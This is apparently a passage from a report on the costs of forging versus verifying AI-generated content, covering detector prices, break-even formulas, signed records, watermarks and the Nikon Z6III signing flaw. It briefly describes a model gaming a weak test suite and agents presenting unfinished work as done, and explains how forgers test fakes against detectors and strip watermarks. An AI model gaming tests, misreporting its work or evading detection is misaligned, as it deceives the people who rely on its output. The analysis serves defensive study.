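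The mathematics and verified software of 2026 fit Wei's prediction well. But easy checking isn't enough to get a problem solved. The reported results from OpenAI's model cover only 372 of about 4,000 problems, even though Lean could have checked proofs for many of the rest. The strong version of Wei's claim is hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so a failure can always mean that the task was impossible or that AI needs more time.

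The evidence is also lopsided because researchers mostly measure AI progress with tests that a computer can score, which makes progress on other tasks harder to see. Video generators have still improved to the point that viewers miss about half of their fakes, although no program can define what makes a video convincing. Wei's claim is more persuasive as a statement about what makes training easier than as a ranking of everything AI can do.

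Training rewards whatever the scoring program measures, which may not be what people want. A model that learns to pass a weak test suite may write a sorting function that always returns 1, 2, 3.

Forgers could use the same method. Because a detector scores content quickly and cheaply, a forger can generate many fakes, keep those that the detector rates as genuine, and train a generator on them. Companies that sell detectors can limit how often each customer uses them, but nobody can limit the use of a detector that anyone can download.

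## Where the two costs cross

Whether faking is now cheaper than checking depends on whether one compares price, value, profit or capacity, and each comparison has its own crossing point. Checking can be worthwhile even when it costs more per item than forging, because a single fake can do thousands of dollars of damage. A forger whose fakes fail 97 times out of 100 may still profit from the other three. And a cheap check is little help to a team that has no time to act on the results.

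### Price per item

Google charges $1.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a text of 1,000 tokens costs $0.0015 to write. Checking a text of about that length costs 18 times as much with GPT-6.1 Sol and 250 times as much through Pangram's API. If the forger uses a frontier model at $40 per million tokens, checking with Sol costs less than writing the text, while checking through Pangram still costs more, but by a smaller margin. The last column of the table assumes that the model also writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

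| Checker | Price of one check | Relative to a $0.0015 text | Relative to a $0.04 text | Relative to a $0.24 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | $0.376 | 250 times | 9.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $0.093 | 62 times | 2.3 times | 0.4 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.027 | 18 times | 0.7 times | 0.1 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.002 | 1.3 times | 0.05 times | 0.01 times |

Without reasoning, writing a text costs as much as checking it with Sol when the writing model's price is $27 per million tokens. With Pangram's API, the two costs are equal at $376 per million tokens. *Pangram 4 alternatives*, a comparison of five AI detectors, reports that the API costs 7.5 times as much per word as Pangram's $20 subscription, so with the subscription the costs would be equal at about $50.

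Checking an image or video can cost less than generating it, though the check is useful only if the detector works. AI or Not's *AI Detection Pricing* lists 6,600 image checks or 13,300 seconds of video checks for $100. An image check therefore costs about 1.5 cents, less than half of what Google charges to generate an image. Checking a five-second clip costs just under four cents, while generating one costs at least 15 cents.

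These ratios also understate the checker's costs, because the checker has to check genuine items too. If a share b of the items are fakes, the checker pays for 1/b checks per fake received. If 1% of the items are fakes, Sol's checks cost $2.70 for each fake, or 68 times the price of a frontier text. The two sides would spend the same only if about 68% of the items were fakes.

Neither side has to match the other's spending, however. An insurer would gladly pay $2.70 to find a forged claim for $3,000.

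### When a check pays for itself

Suppose an organisation accepts every item that it doesn't check. Each fake it accepts costs it L, each genuine item it wrongly rejects costs it D, and each check costs c. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, a check saves b × r × L on average, because the item has to be a fake and the check has to catch it. The average cost is the fee plus the risk of a false alarm, so the check pays when

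b × r × L > c + (1 − b) × f × D.

Collecting the terms that contain b on the left gives b × (r × L + f × D) > c + f × D. The organisation should therefore check when

b > (c + f × D) / (r × L + f × D).

Suppose a website that publishes readers' essays loses $1 in trust for each fake and $100 for each false accusation, because a good contributor leaves. The table shows how common fakes must be for checking to be worthwhile, both in this case and if a fake costs $100 instead. The last row applies the same losses to a site that publishes video clips and assumes that BitMind's detector is free.

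| Check | Fee | Recall | False positive rate | Threshold if a fake costs $1 | Threshold if a fake costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $0.093 | 97% | 0.01% | 11% | 0.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.027 | 99% | 0.10% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Pangram 4.1 | $0.376 | 97% | 0% | 39% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.002 | 93% | 2.15% | 70% | 2.3% |
| BitMind, video | $0 | 24% | 1% | 81% | 4% |

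Errors can cost far more than the fee. DeepSeek's check costs a fifth of a cent, but its false alarms cost an average of $2.15 per genuine essay. The video detector is free in this example, yet it would be worth using only on a site where more than 81% of clips were fake. A fee of four cents would raise that threshold only to 84%.

Small changes in the error rates also move the thresholds a lot. Gemini flagged 0.5% of apparently human news articles. If it wrongly flagged the same share of genuine essays, its threshold would rise from 11% to 40%.

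Combining two checks can work much better than choosing one. The site could run DeepSeek on every essay and send only the flagged ones to Gemini. It would then pay Gemini's fee on few genuine essays, and it would accuse a writer only if both models flagged the essay. The pair would catch about 90% of the fakes. Even if DeepSeek also flagged every genuine essay that Gemini flags, the threshold would be only about 1.7%.

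If the fee is higher than r × L, the check costs more than it saves at any base rate. For example, it isn't worth paying an editor $50 for an hour spent checking an essay to prevent a $1 loss.

#### Whose loss counts

The organisation that pays for a check often bears only part of the damage from a fake. Catalini and colleagues include this in their economic model of AI as the fraction of the social cost that a company bears itself. If the essay site bore only a tenth of the $1 loss, Sol's threshold would rise from 12% to 64%, and the site would skip checks that are worthwhile for its readers.

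*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) contrasts courts with content platforms. Judges have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations made up by AI, and lawyers now check their briefs because not checking costs more. If looking up a citation costs $10 and always gives the right answer, and each false citation costs the lawyer $100, checking saves money when more than 10% of citations are false. With a $5,000 sanction, that threshold falls to 0.2%. YouTube, by contrast, requires creators to disclose realistic AI content but states that disclosure doesn't limit their reach or earnings. A platform that earns the same from AI videos as from other videos has little reason to pay to tell them apart.

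#### Rejecting everything

An organisation can also stop accepting items altogether, as SocArXiv did for a while with most papers about AI. That costs (1 − b) × D per item, because it turns away all the genuine ones. Checking is better than this only when

b < ((1 − f) × D − c) / ((1 − f) × D + (1 − r) × L).

Suppose a moderator spends six minutes reading each submission, at a cost of $5, and catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly rejects 10% of the genuine submissions. If accepting a fake costs $20 and losing a genuine submission costs $10, reading is the cheapest option only when between 32% and 36% of submissions are fakes. Below that range, accepting everything is cheaper, and above it, rejecting everything is cheaper. Halving the reading time would widen the range to between 18% and 59%. Slow and unreliable checks can therefore drop out of use quite suddenly when the share of fakes rises.

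### What happens when buyers stop checking

In a 1970 paper on used cars, the economist George Akerlof described how hidden quality can damage a market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls, and buyers then offer even less.

Cao applies this to work that takes people years of learning. If a share λ of the work on offer is of this kind and worth q_H, and the rest is worth q_L, buyers who don't check will pay

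λ × q_H + (1 − λ) × q_L.

Suppose skilled work is worth $100 and costs $70 to produce, while an AI imitation is worth $20. When 70% of the work is skilled, buyers pay $76 and the skilled producers stay. At 60%, buyers pay $68, which doesn't cover the $70 cost, so skilled producers start to leave and the price falls towards $20.

This spiral depends on buyers having no other way to judge quality. On Freelancer.com, employers turned to reputation scores when written proposals lost their value, and Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring or wages in the first five months. The spiral also depends on the imitation being worse. If AI work were just as good, a buyer who never asked about its origin would lose little by not checking, although one who had paid for human work would still have received a fake.

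Buyers used to avoid much of this problem by relying on costly signals of the kind Michael Spence described. Suppose a careful proposal is worth $26 to a programmer, and writing one takes $10 of an able programmer's time but $40 of a weak one's. The reward lies between the two costs, so only the able programmer writes one, and the employer can tell the two apart without paying for a check. When a language model can write either programmer's proposal for a cent, both send one, and the employer has to pay for a check or choose without one.

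### The forger's break-even

If a detector catches a share r of fakes, a forger has to make 1/(1 − r) of them for each one that survives. If each fake has a marginal cost of m, each survivor costs m/(1 − r). A detector that catches 97% of fakes therefore multiplies the forger's cost by 33, but this raises a cost of $0.0015 to only five cents. Even a text from a frontier model with reasoning, at 24 cents, would cost only $8 per survivor.

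Detection deters much more when a failed attempt costs the forger something else. If k is the cost of delivering each fake and P is what the forger loses whenever a check catches one, a surviving fake costs

(m + k + r × P) / (1 − r).

Suppose each text that the detector catches costs the forger an account worth $1. At 97% recall, this penalty raises the cost per surviving text from five cents to $32. At 24% recall, it raises the cost to only 32 cents. Penalties and good detectors therefore work better together, and a platform that improves only one of them may achieve little.

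A text that survives the detector must still deceive someone. If one in 1,000 surviving texts does, the forger breaks even at $50 per success without the account penalty and at about $32,000 with it. Many small frauds could earn $50, but few texts could earn $32,000.

Delivery costs can matter as much as penalties. The phone gang in the earlier example paid ten cents a call, succeeded once in 1,000 calls, and kept $4,000 from each success. Suppose a phone company detected 97% of the synthetic voices, but only after the gang had paid for the full call. The gang would then need about 33,000 calls for one success, which would cost $3,333 and leave a profit of $667. At a detection rate of 97.5%, the gang would make no profit. A comparable detector would not stop a fraud that sends texts at $0.0015 each, unless the forger also paid for accounts or delivery.

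A forger can also test fakes privately before sending them. With Gemini 4 Carbon as the detector, each attempt would cost $0.0015 to write and 9.3 cents to test. At 97% recall, a text that passes would cost $3.15, about a tenth of the $32 that the forger would otherwise spend, mostly on lost accounts. This works only if the forger knows which detector the platform uses and can use it too, so a platform could make private testing harder by keeping its choice secret.

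### When checkers run out of hours

A checker can afford every check and still not have time for them. With V items a week, t hours per item and H hours available, a team fails Ma's condition for keeping up when

V × t > H.

Suppose each of curl's seven security team members has three hours a week for the project, or 21 hours in all. The team can keep up with seven reports a week only if each takes no more than three hours of combined work. If each takes four, the team falls seven hours further behind every week. After a year, the backlog would be 364 hours, or more than 17 weeks of the team's time.

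Reviewers who are short of time can also check each paper less thoroughly. Cao cites a field report on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major AI conference. At least 50 contained fabricated citations, and three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers without noticing. Looking up 40 references at two minutes each would take 80 minutes per paper. Cao argues that reviewers could do this for any one paper but not for all the papers they have to review. This check hardly needs an expert, though, because software can search a database for a cited title.

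#### Screening with software

A detector reduces human work by passing on only the items it flags, which are a share b × r + (1 − b) × f of the total. Suppose a newsroom has 56 working hours a day, each human check takes an hour, and 1% of incoming videos are fakes. Without a detector, the newsroom can check 56 videos a day. With BitMind's error rates, only about 1.2% of videos would need a human check, so the team could handle about 4,500 a day. But about 45 of those 4,500 videos would be fakes, and the detector would miss 34 of them.

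Screening text with Gemini 4 Carbon's error rates would reduce the work by a similar factor and miss only about 3% of the fakes. Because even a poor detector can shorten the queue, a shorter queue doesn't show that the screening works.

#### Choosing what to check

Some organisations can choose which items to rely on. Reuters needs to fully check only the dozen or so items it might publish in a day. If each check takes four hours, that is about 48 hours of work a day, however many other items arrive. The maintainers of curl can't ignore most of the reports they receive, because any of them might describe a real flaw.

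In 1979, the economist Robert Townsend worked out when an audit is worth paying for. In his model, a borrower knows how well her business has done, but a lender has to pay to find out. The best contract sets a fixed repayment, and the lender audits only when the borrower claims she can't afford it. A borrower who pays in full has nothing to gain from lying about her profits, so auditing her would waste money. By the same logic, a bank doesn't need to check the voice of a caller who asks about opening hours, but it should call back on a known number if the caller wants to move money.

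Random checks can also deter forgers if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a successful fake earns the forger G, getting caught costs P, the organisation checks a random share q of items, and each check catches a fake with probability r. Faking loses money on average when q × r exceeds G/(G + P). If the gain is $100, the penalty is $900 and checks catch nearly every fake, the organisation needs to check only about one item in ten. Deterrence requires senders to have something to lose, such as a licence or an established account.

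*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates readers with a limited budget of effort for checking answers written by people or ChatGPT. They weigh their trust in each type of source against the stakes, which are high for medical questions and low for casual ones. These readers checked 34.5% of the answers, while readers with unlimited effort checked 70.2%. The limit raised a measure of serious mistakes by only four percentage points. The simulation suggests that people can skip many checks with little harm if they choose well, but its readers follow a formula that weighs the effort of checking against its benefits, and real people may choose much less carefully.

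### The Catalini, Hui and Wu model

Catalini and colleagues extend the comparison from single items to the whole economy. They ask which tasks AI agents can do cheaply and which of those tasks people can afford to verify. An agent's work can also be fake, if the agent presents it as finished and correct when it isn't.

For each task i, the cost to automate is

c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C × (A + K_IP)).

H_i measures the task's complexity, K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is a company's private data. Doubling the computing power halves the cost.

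The cost to verify is

c_H(i) = w(S) × t(i) / S,

where S is the verifier's experience, w(S) is the value of her time and t(i) is how long it takes for the outcome to become clear. That delay is milliseconds for an error that a compiler reports and years for an investment in a start-up. An expert can do other work while she waits, so the formula makes more sense if the delay stands for the risk she carries by vouching for the result.

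More experience lowers the cost of verification only if pay rises more slowly than experience. Suppose a novice with experience 1 earns $50 an hour, so a ten-hour task costs $500 to verify. An expert with experience 2 needs only five hours, which costs $400 if the expert earns $80 an hour but $600 at $120 an hour.

AI does a task when the cost of automating it, c_A, is below the human wage, w. People can afford to verify the work when the cost of checking it, c_H, is below a budget, B. These two limits divide work into four zones.

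| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A proof written in Lean |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A ten-year corporate strategy |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Mentoring a young scientist |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. Imagine ten equally important tasks, with four in the safe zone, four in the risk zone and one in each of the others. Eight are cheap to automate and five are affordable to verify, so the gap is 30%, even though the risk zone holds 40% of the tasks. The gap is smaller because it also subtracts the artisan task, which is affordable to verify but isn't done by AI. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that the risk zone drives the danger.

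They expect the gap to widen because computing power keeps growing, while people gain experience mainly by doing work that AI is taking over. In a simplified version of the model, experience levels off at the time people spend on work and practice divided by the rate at which skills fade. If automation halves that time, experience eventually halves too, and each check costs twice as much unless pay falls. Better monitoring tools, training in simulations and signed records of what an agent did could slow or reverse the trend.

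Catalini and colleagues assume the shapes of the cost curves and choose illustrative values for their graphs. They haven't estimated any of this from data, so the model can't show how large the risk zone is today or how fast it is growing. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits their account of lost training, but it doesn't measure anyone's ability to verify work.

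#### Can AI do the verifying?

The model's main assumption is that human time limits verification, but cheap AI checkers seem to contradict it. Having GPT-6.1 Sol judge who wrote a text costs 2.7 cents, and confirming the Riemann proof with a proof checker cost about 17 cents. Neither check involved an expert reading the item.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If a machine can measure whether work passes a check, such as a unit test, Catalini and colleagues count the check as execution, not verification. On that definition, human time will always limit verification, because any check that software takes over no longer qualifies. It is more useful to ask how much checking is left for people, and the sharp fall in the cost of formal verification suggests that this amount can shrink quickly in some fields.

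Catalini and colleagues also consider AI checkers directly. A company can use whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, so the cost to verify becomes

min(w(S) × t(i) / S, ξ / K_C),

where ξ is the computing that a check needs. As computing power grows, the machine's cost falls towards zero. Their objection is that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI whose work it checks.

If an agent makes a serious error in 5% of its tasks and a checker misses 10% of those errors, 0.5% of tasks contain an error that nobody catches. If the checker was trained similarly to the agent and misses 80% of its errors, the figure rises to 4%. Adding a second checker with exactly the same blind spots leaves it at 4%.

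In the model, this determines how closely agents follow human intentions. Catalini and colleagues call that alignment and measure it from 0 to 1. With a positive gap, it settles at

T / (T + η × gap),

where T is the human time spent on oversight and η is how strongly agents drift when nobody can verify their work. Relying on AI checkers makes the gap look smaller but multiplies η by a penalty for shared errors.

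Whether AI checkers raise or lower alignment depends on the size of that penalty. If T is 0.5, η is 1 and the gap is 0.4, alignment is 0.56. If AI checkers then reduce the measured gap to 0.05 and the penalty is 10, alignment falls to 0.5, although verification appears to have improved. With a penalty of 5, it rises to 0.67, and with a penalty of 8, it stays the same. Catalini and colleagues assume only that the penalty is much greater than 1, which doesn't settle whether alignment rises or falls.

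Desai and colleagues offer indirect evidence from text detection. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both rated Sol's stories as more AI-like than Opus's, so neither seemed to favor its own writing. But different models' explanations largely cited the same evidence and interpreted it the same way. A second opinion from another company's model may therefore be less independent than the customer expects. A proof checker such as Lean's kernel avoids this problem, but only for formally stated work.

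## How signed records and watermarks work, and what they cost

Signed records and watermarks move part of the work of checking an item to when it is created, whereas detectors and human checkers start when the item reaches them. A signed record gives an item's provenance, and nobody can alter it unnoticed. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI company puts into content when generating it. Either one makes the later check simpler, because the checker is looking for something put there on purpose.

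### One photograph under Content Credentials

Content Credentials is an open standard for signed records, published by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It relies on three cryptographic tools:

- A hash is a number of fixed length that software calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different number.
- A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a matching public key.
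- A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation that checkers already trust, that a public key belongs to a particular company, product or person.

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, and her newspaper crops it.

1. The camera calculates a hash of the image.
2. It writes a record, known as a manifest, that contains the hash, the camera model and the time. It signs the record with a secret key from a protected chip and attaches everything to the file.
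3. The newspaper's editing program hashes the cropped version, adds an entry that describes the crop and refers to the camera's record, and signs that entry with its own key.
4. A reader's software hashes the picture again and compares the result with the hash in the latest entry.
5. The software checks the signatures and confirms that the certificates come from trusted issuers, who haven't withdrawn them.

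If everything matches, nobody has altered the picture since the newspaper signed it. The reader still has to trust the signers. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of these methods, stress that a valid record doesn't prove that the content is true. (Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has a stake in the standard.)

If someone changes one pixel, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. It would fail in the same way if someone had added a drowning child, so a failed check doesn't show how much has changed. The forger can't repair the record by inserting the new hash, because that would require a new signature from the newspaper's key. She could sign with her own key, but then the certificate wouldn't be the newspaper's.

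Removing the record is much easier. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove or break it. If the flood photograph has no record, the reader can't tell whether somebody removed the record or the camera never made one.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, then drawing one at random. Google's watermark, SynthID, changes how that token is drawn. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

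SynthID uses the last four tokens and a secret key to give each possible next token a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. In the simplest version, it draws two candidates from the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. If the text so far is "The lake was" and the candidates are "calm" with a score of 0 and "cold" with a score of 1, the text continues with "cold". After other words, "calm" might score higher. Averaged over all the possible scores, each word is as likely to be chosen as it was without the watermark.

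The detector needs the text and the key, but not the language model. It recalculates every token's score and takes the average. In unmarked text, about half of the tokens score 1. In marked text, the winner of two different candidates scores 1 three times in four, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. If c is the chance that both candidates are the same word, the expected share of tokens that score 1 is

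1/2 + (1 − c)/4.

If c is 60%, a marked text of 200 tokens has about 120 that score 1, compared with about 100 in an unmarked text. A detector that flags texts with at least 117 such tokens would catch about 70% of marked texts and wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked ones. With 800 tokens and the same false positive rate, it would catch nearly all marked texts.

The real system uses a knockout tournament, usually with 30 rounds and new scores in each, which gives a stronger signal from the same number of tokens. The watermark still depends on the model having a choice of words. If a user asks for the capital of France, the candidates will almost always all be "Paris", and the answer will carry no usable mark.

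Changing one word does little damage to the watermark because it affects only the scores of that word and the next four tokens, leaving 195 of 200 unchanged. A thorough paraphrase changes nearly all the scores, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the watermark.

In a live test on nearly 20 million responses from Google's chatbot Gemini, users' approval and disapproval rates differed by no more than 0.02% between watermarked and unwatermarked text. On a smaller model, the watermark raised the time per token by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would also watermark their text through small changes in word choice, according to *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026). InfoQ (2026) reports that this adds no tokens, delay or charge.

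### How an image watermark works

SynthID marks images differently. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that after the image generator finishes a picture, a second neural network, the encoder, slightly changes the pixels. A third network, the decoder, looks for the resulting pattern. Google trains the encoder and decoder together on pictures that it crops, compresses and distorts, so that the decoder learns to find the marks after such edits while the encoder has to keep them invisible.

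The encoder adds the watermark to finished pictures, so the same watermark can work with many image generators. The mark can also carry data. The version Google offers to partners fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel picture, enough for a reference number. A longer message or a more durable mark tends to be more visible, and marks are harder to hide in plain logos and simple drawings.

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edit, including rotation, noise and photo filters. They set the threshold so that the decoder would wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. It found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each edit varied at random, and 99.72% when each edit was at its strongest. The next-best method found 90.62% and 83.37%.

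These results come from Google's own test and cover ordinary edits, not deliberate attacks. They are still much better than those of the detectors described earlier, which rely on unintended traces. At these error rates, if 1% of the images a platform checks carry the mark, about 91% of its flags would be correct.

OpenAI now puts both Content Credentials and SynthID into its images. The table shows what a checker would find in one of these images after various changes.

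| What happens to the picture | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid | Found |
| One pixel changes | Hash doesn't match | Found |
| A platform strips the metadata | No record | Found |
| A platform compresses the picture | No record, or hash doesn't match | Almost always found |
| Someone uses a watermark removal tool | No record, or hash doesn't match | May be gone |

### Why a missing mark proves little

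Which method works better depends on whether the person sharing an item wants to keep the evidence of its origin. A photographer wants people to believe her picture, so she has a reason to preserve its signature. A forger who passes off an AI picture as a photograph has a reason to remove its watermark. Signatures therefore work best for vouching for genuine items, and watermarks for identifying AI output whose users aren't trying to hide its origin, although checking for watermarks also catches forgers who neglect to remove them.

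A watermark is good evidence that somebody used a particular company's AI. If a check finds no watermark, the item may be genuine, another company's model may have made it, or somebody may have removed the mark. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public detector that covers content from Google and its partners, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. A forger can avoid this detector by running an open-weight model that adds no watermark.

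Suppose 10% of the pictures a newsroom receives are AI-generated, and half of those carry a watermark that the detector always finds. A picture with no watermark then has about a 5% chance of being AI-generated. If forgers mostly avoid generators that add watermarks, so that only one AI picture in ten carries one, the chance is about 9%, only slightly lower than the 10% before the check.

A missing signature is also weak evidence that a photograph is fake, because most genuine photographs don't have one. OpenAI's verification tool for its own images gives no definite answer when it finds neither a signed record nor a watermark.

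Even an accurate mark can mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI editing tool to make a trivial change to an authentic photograph. The tool correctly marks the result as AI-edited, and the attacker can then use the mark to discredit the whole scene. A signed record can limit the damage if it includes a small copy of the original and shows where the edit was made.

### The limits of robust watermarks

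Only a small share of all possible pictures can carry a given watermark, since otherwise the detector would often flag unmarked ones. An attacker can exploit this by making many small random changes and keeping those that leave the picture looking as good as before. After enough changes, the picture will probably no longer carry the watermark. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that no watermark can withstand this attack under certain assumptions, mainly that the attacker can judge a picture's quality and make changes that preserve it.

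The proof doesn't show how difficult or expensive removal is in practice. A watermark can still deter a forger if removing it takes more money or skill than the fake is worth. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make important attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. But Young and colleagues cite recent experiments in which researchers removed watermarks almost perfectly, with little loss of image or sound quality.

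A public watermark detector, like any other detector, lets attackers test their altered pictures privately. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone. Google opened its detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026).

An attacker who learns to forge a watermark can add it to real photographs, which the detector will then label as AI-generated. A company can guard against this by also storing a fingerprint of each picture it generates. The fingerprint is a short code that stays nearly the same after minor edits, and the company trusts a watermark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. This makes forgery harder, but the company has to pay to maintain a growing database.

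### Fixed and marginal costs

Both methods cost far more to set up than to use.

| | Signed records | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Secure hardware, certificates, key management, changes to cameras, editing programs and platforms | Developing the watermark and detector, protecting keys, supporting old versions |
| Marginal cost of marking | A fraction of a second of computing, plus storage | 0.57% more time per token in Google's text test; less than 10% more time is Google's aim for images |
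| Marginal cost of checking | One hash and a few signature checks | One run of a detector |

Young and colleagues discuss the expenses of signed records but give no prices, so the amounts here are illustrative. Suppose a camera company spends $5 million on software, certification and key management. If it sells 500,000 cameras, that adds $10 to the cost of each one, or a twentieth of a cent per picture if each camera takes 20,000 pictures. If it sells only 5,000 cameras, that adds $1,000 to each, which few buyers would pay for a signature. A secure chip would add to the cost of every camera.

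The amount of new hardware and software needed for signing depends on the device. Young and colleagues note that current Android phones and iPhones can already protect the signing program and prove that nobody has modified it. Personal computers are harder to secure because their owners can replace or alter almost any program. To sign safely on them, developers would have to rebuild most applications so that the sensitive parts run in a protected area.

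Checking a signature costs almost nothing. A processor thread that hashes 500 megabytes a second takes a fiftieth of a second to hash a 10-megabyte photograph, and each signature check takes well under a millisecond. At the five cents per thread-hour assumed earlier for proof checking, one dollar would pay for checking about 3.6 million photographs. AI or Not would charge about $55,000 to run its detector on the same number of images. Downloading the photographs would probably cost more than checking their signatures.

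Storage is also cheap per item. Keeping a 100-kilobyte record for each of a billion pictures takes 100 terabytes, which costs $2,000 a month at an assumed monthly price of two cents per gigabyte. Video fingerprints cost more to store because a company may need one for every frame. A person may also have to review matches, since different items can have similar fingerprints.

Watermarks spread their fixed cost in the same way. Google says more than 180 billion pieces of content carry its SynthID watermark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). Even if SynthID had cost $100 million to develop, that would be less than a tenth of a cent per item. A detector that checked ten images a second on a GPU rented for $3 an hour would cost less than a hundredth of a cent per image.

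Those checks could still become the largest running expense. Gowal and colleagues expect detection to run orders of magnitude more often than marking, because social networks and search engines may want to test most of what they handle. Old watermarks add to the expense because Google has to keep detecting every version it has released. It can update its decoder at any time, but it can't change the watermarks in pictures people have already downloaded.

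A certificate that identifies a photographer can also put her in danger if she is documenting abuses by her own government. Microsoft has released a prototype that aims to hide the signer's identity while still letting others check the signature.

### How signed records fail

A thief who steals a signing key can attach a valid signature to any picture. The company can revoke the certificate, but only after it learns of the theft, and the revocation works only if checkers look for it. An attacker may not need to copy the key, because a chip on a personal computer may keep the key secret but still let the wrong program sign with it.

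C2PA's newer rules give certificates different security levels, so a checker can tell a well-protected device from a weak one. But Young and colleagues point out that there is no guidance yet on how to show those levels to the public. A reader who sees the same symbol on pictures from both kinds of device will probably trust them equally.

A forger can also display an AI picture on a high-quality screen and photograph it with a signing camera. Every entry in the record would then be true, because the camera did take that photograph at that time. A signature on the pixels alone can't reveal the flat screen, but extra measurements, such as the distance to different parts of the scene, could.

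#### The Nikon Z6III

In August 2025, the Z6III became the first Nikon camera to support the company's signing service, designed mainly for media organisations and creators who need to show their work is trustworthy. On 4 September, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a Z6III owner, Adam Horshack, had made the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. The camera can combine several exposures into one picture, and it accepted an image from another camera as one of them. The signed result passed a check by a public verification tool.

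PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that Nikon confirmed a problem the next day and suspended the service. Horshack then obtained a valid signature for a wholly AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the suspension had only stopped new users from installing certificates and did not affect cameras that already had one.

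Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, but heise online's *Photo news* reported that other verification sites continued to accept the falsified images. Revoking all the certificates also affects honest photographers, because a checker can't tell their signatures from those on fakes.

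The camera's software gave the signing system a picture that it should have refused, so Horshack didn't need to steal a key or break the cryptography. For a forger, finding such a flaw is a fixed cost. If it takes 200 hours of work at $50 an hour, the first signed fake costs $10,000, but a thousand cost $10 each. Quick revocation raises the cost per fake by limiting how many the forger can use. Horshack reported the flaw publicly, but a criminal would have had good reason to keep it secret.

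### Combining the methods

When a picture loses its signed record, a watermark can help recover it. Companies mostly use watermarks to mark AI output, but a watermark can also carry a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the record.

Young and colleagues listed 60 possible outcomes of checking a file for a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint. They assumed that a company had created and signed the file in a secure data centre. Only 20 outcomes gave high confidence in the file's origin. In 16 of them, the attached record was valid and its hash matched the file. In the other four, the attached record was missing or didn't match, but the watermark led to a stored record that matched. A fingerprint match alone never gave high confidence.

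The combined check doesn't necessarily work a third of the time, because some outcomes are much more common than others. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable evidence until more companies adopt the standard. They also conclude that ordinary cameras without secure hardware can't provide high confidence when they sign offline.

They recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results by default and leave weaker evidence to investigators, who know how it can mislead. The public would see fewer results but would be less likely to mistake a forged watermark or a chance fingerprint match for proof.

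Suppose the newspaper adds a watermark to the flood photograph before signing and publishing it. If a platform strips the record but doesn't change the pixels, software can use the watermark to find the stored record and confirm that the picture matches it exactly. If the platform also compresses the picture, the watermark still leads to the record, but the hash no longer matches, so the software can't rule out tampering. A journalist could then compare the picture with the newspaper's original. If that takes two minutes at $50 an hour, it costs $1.67, compared with $200 for a four-hour investigation of a picture with no record.

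## How many genuine items must be signed before signatures help

A valid signature can be evidence that a photograph is genuine even if only one camera in the world produces signatures. But most photographs are unsigned, and how strongly a missing signature suggests a fake depends on how many genuine photographs are signed.

### What a missing signature reveals

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 photographs, of which 100 are fakes, and forgers can't obtain valid signatures. If none are signed, each photograph has a 10% chance of being fake. If half of the 900 genuine photographs are signed, the unsigned ones are the other 450 and the 100 fakes, so an unsigned photograph has an 18% chance of being fake. If 90% of the genuine photographs are signed, that chance rises to 53%.

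In general, if a share p of items are fakes and a share a of genuine items have signatures, the chance that an unsigned item is fake is

p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − a)).

| Genuine items with signatures | Chance if 1% of items are fakes | Chance if 10% are fakes | Chance if 50% are fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 67% |
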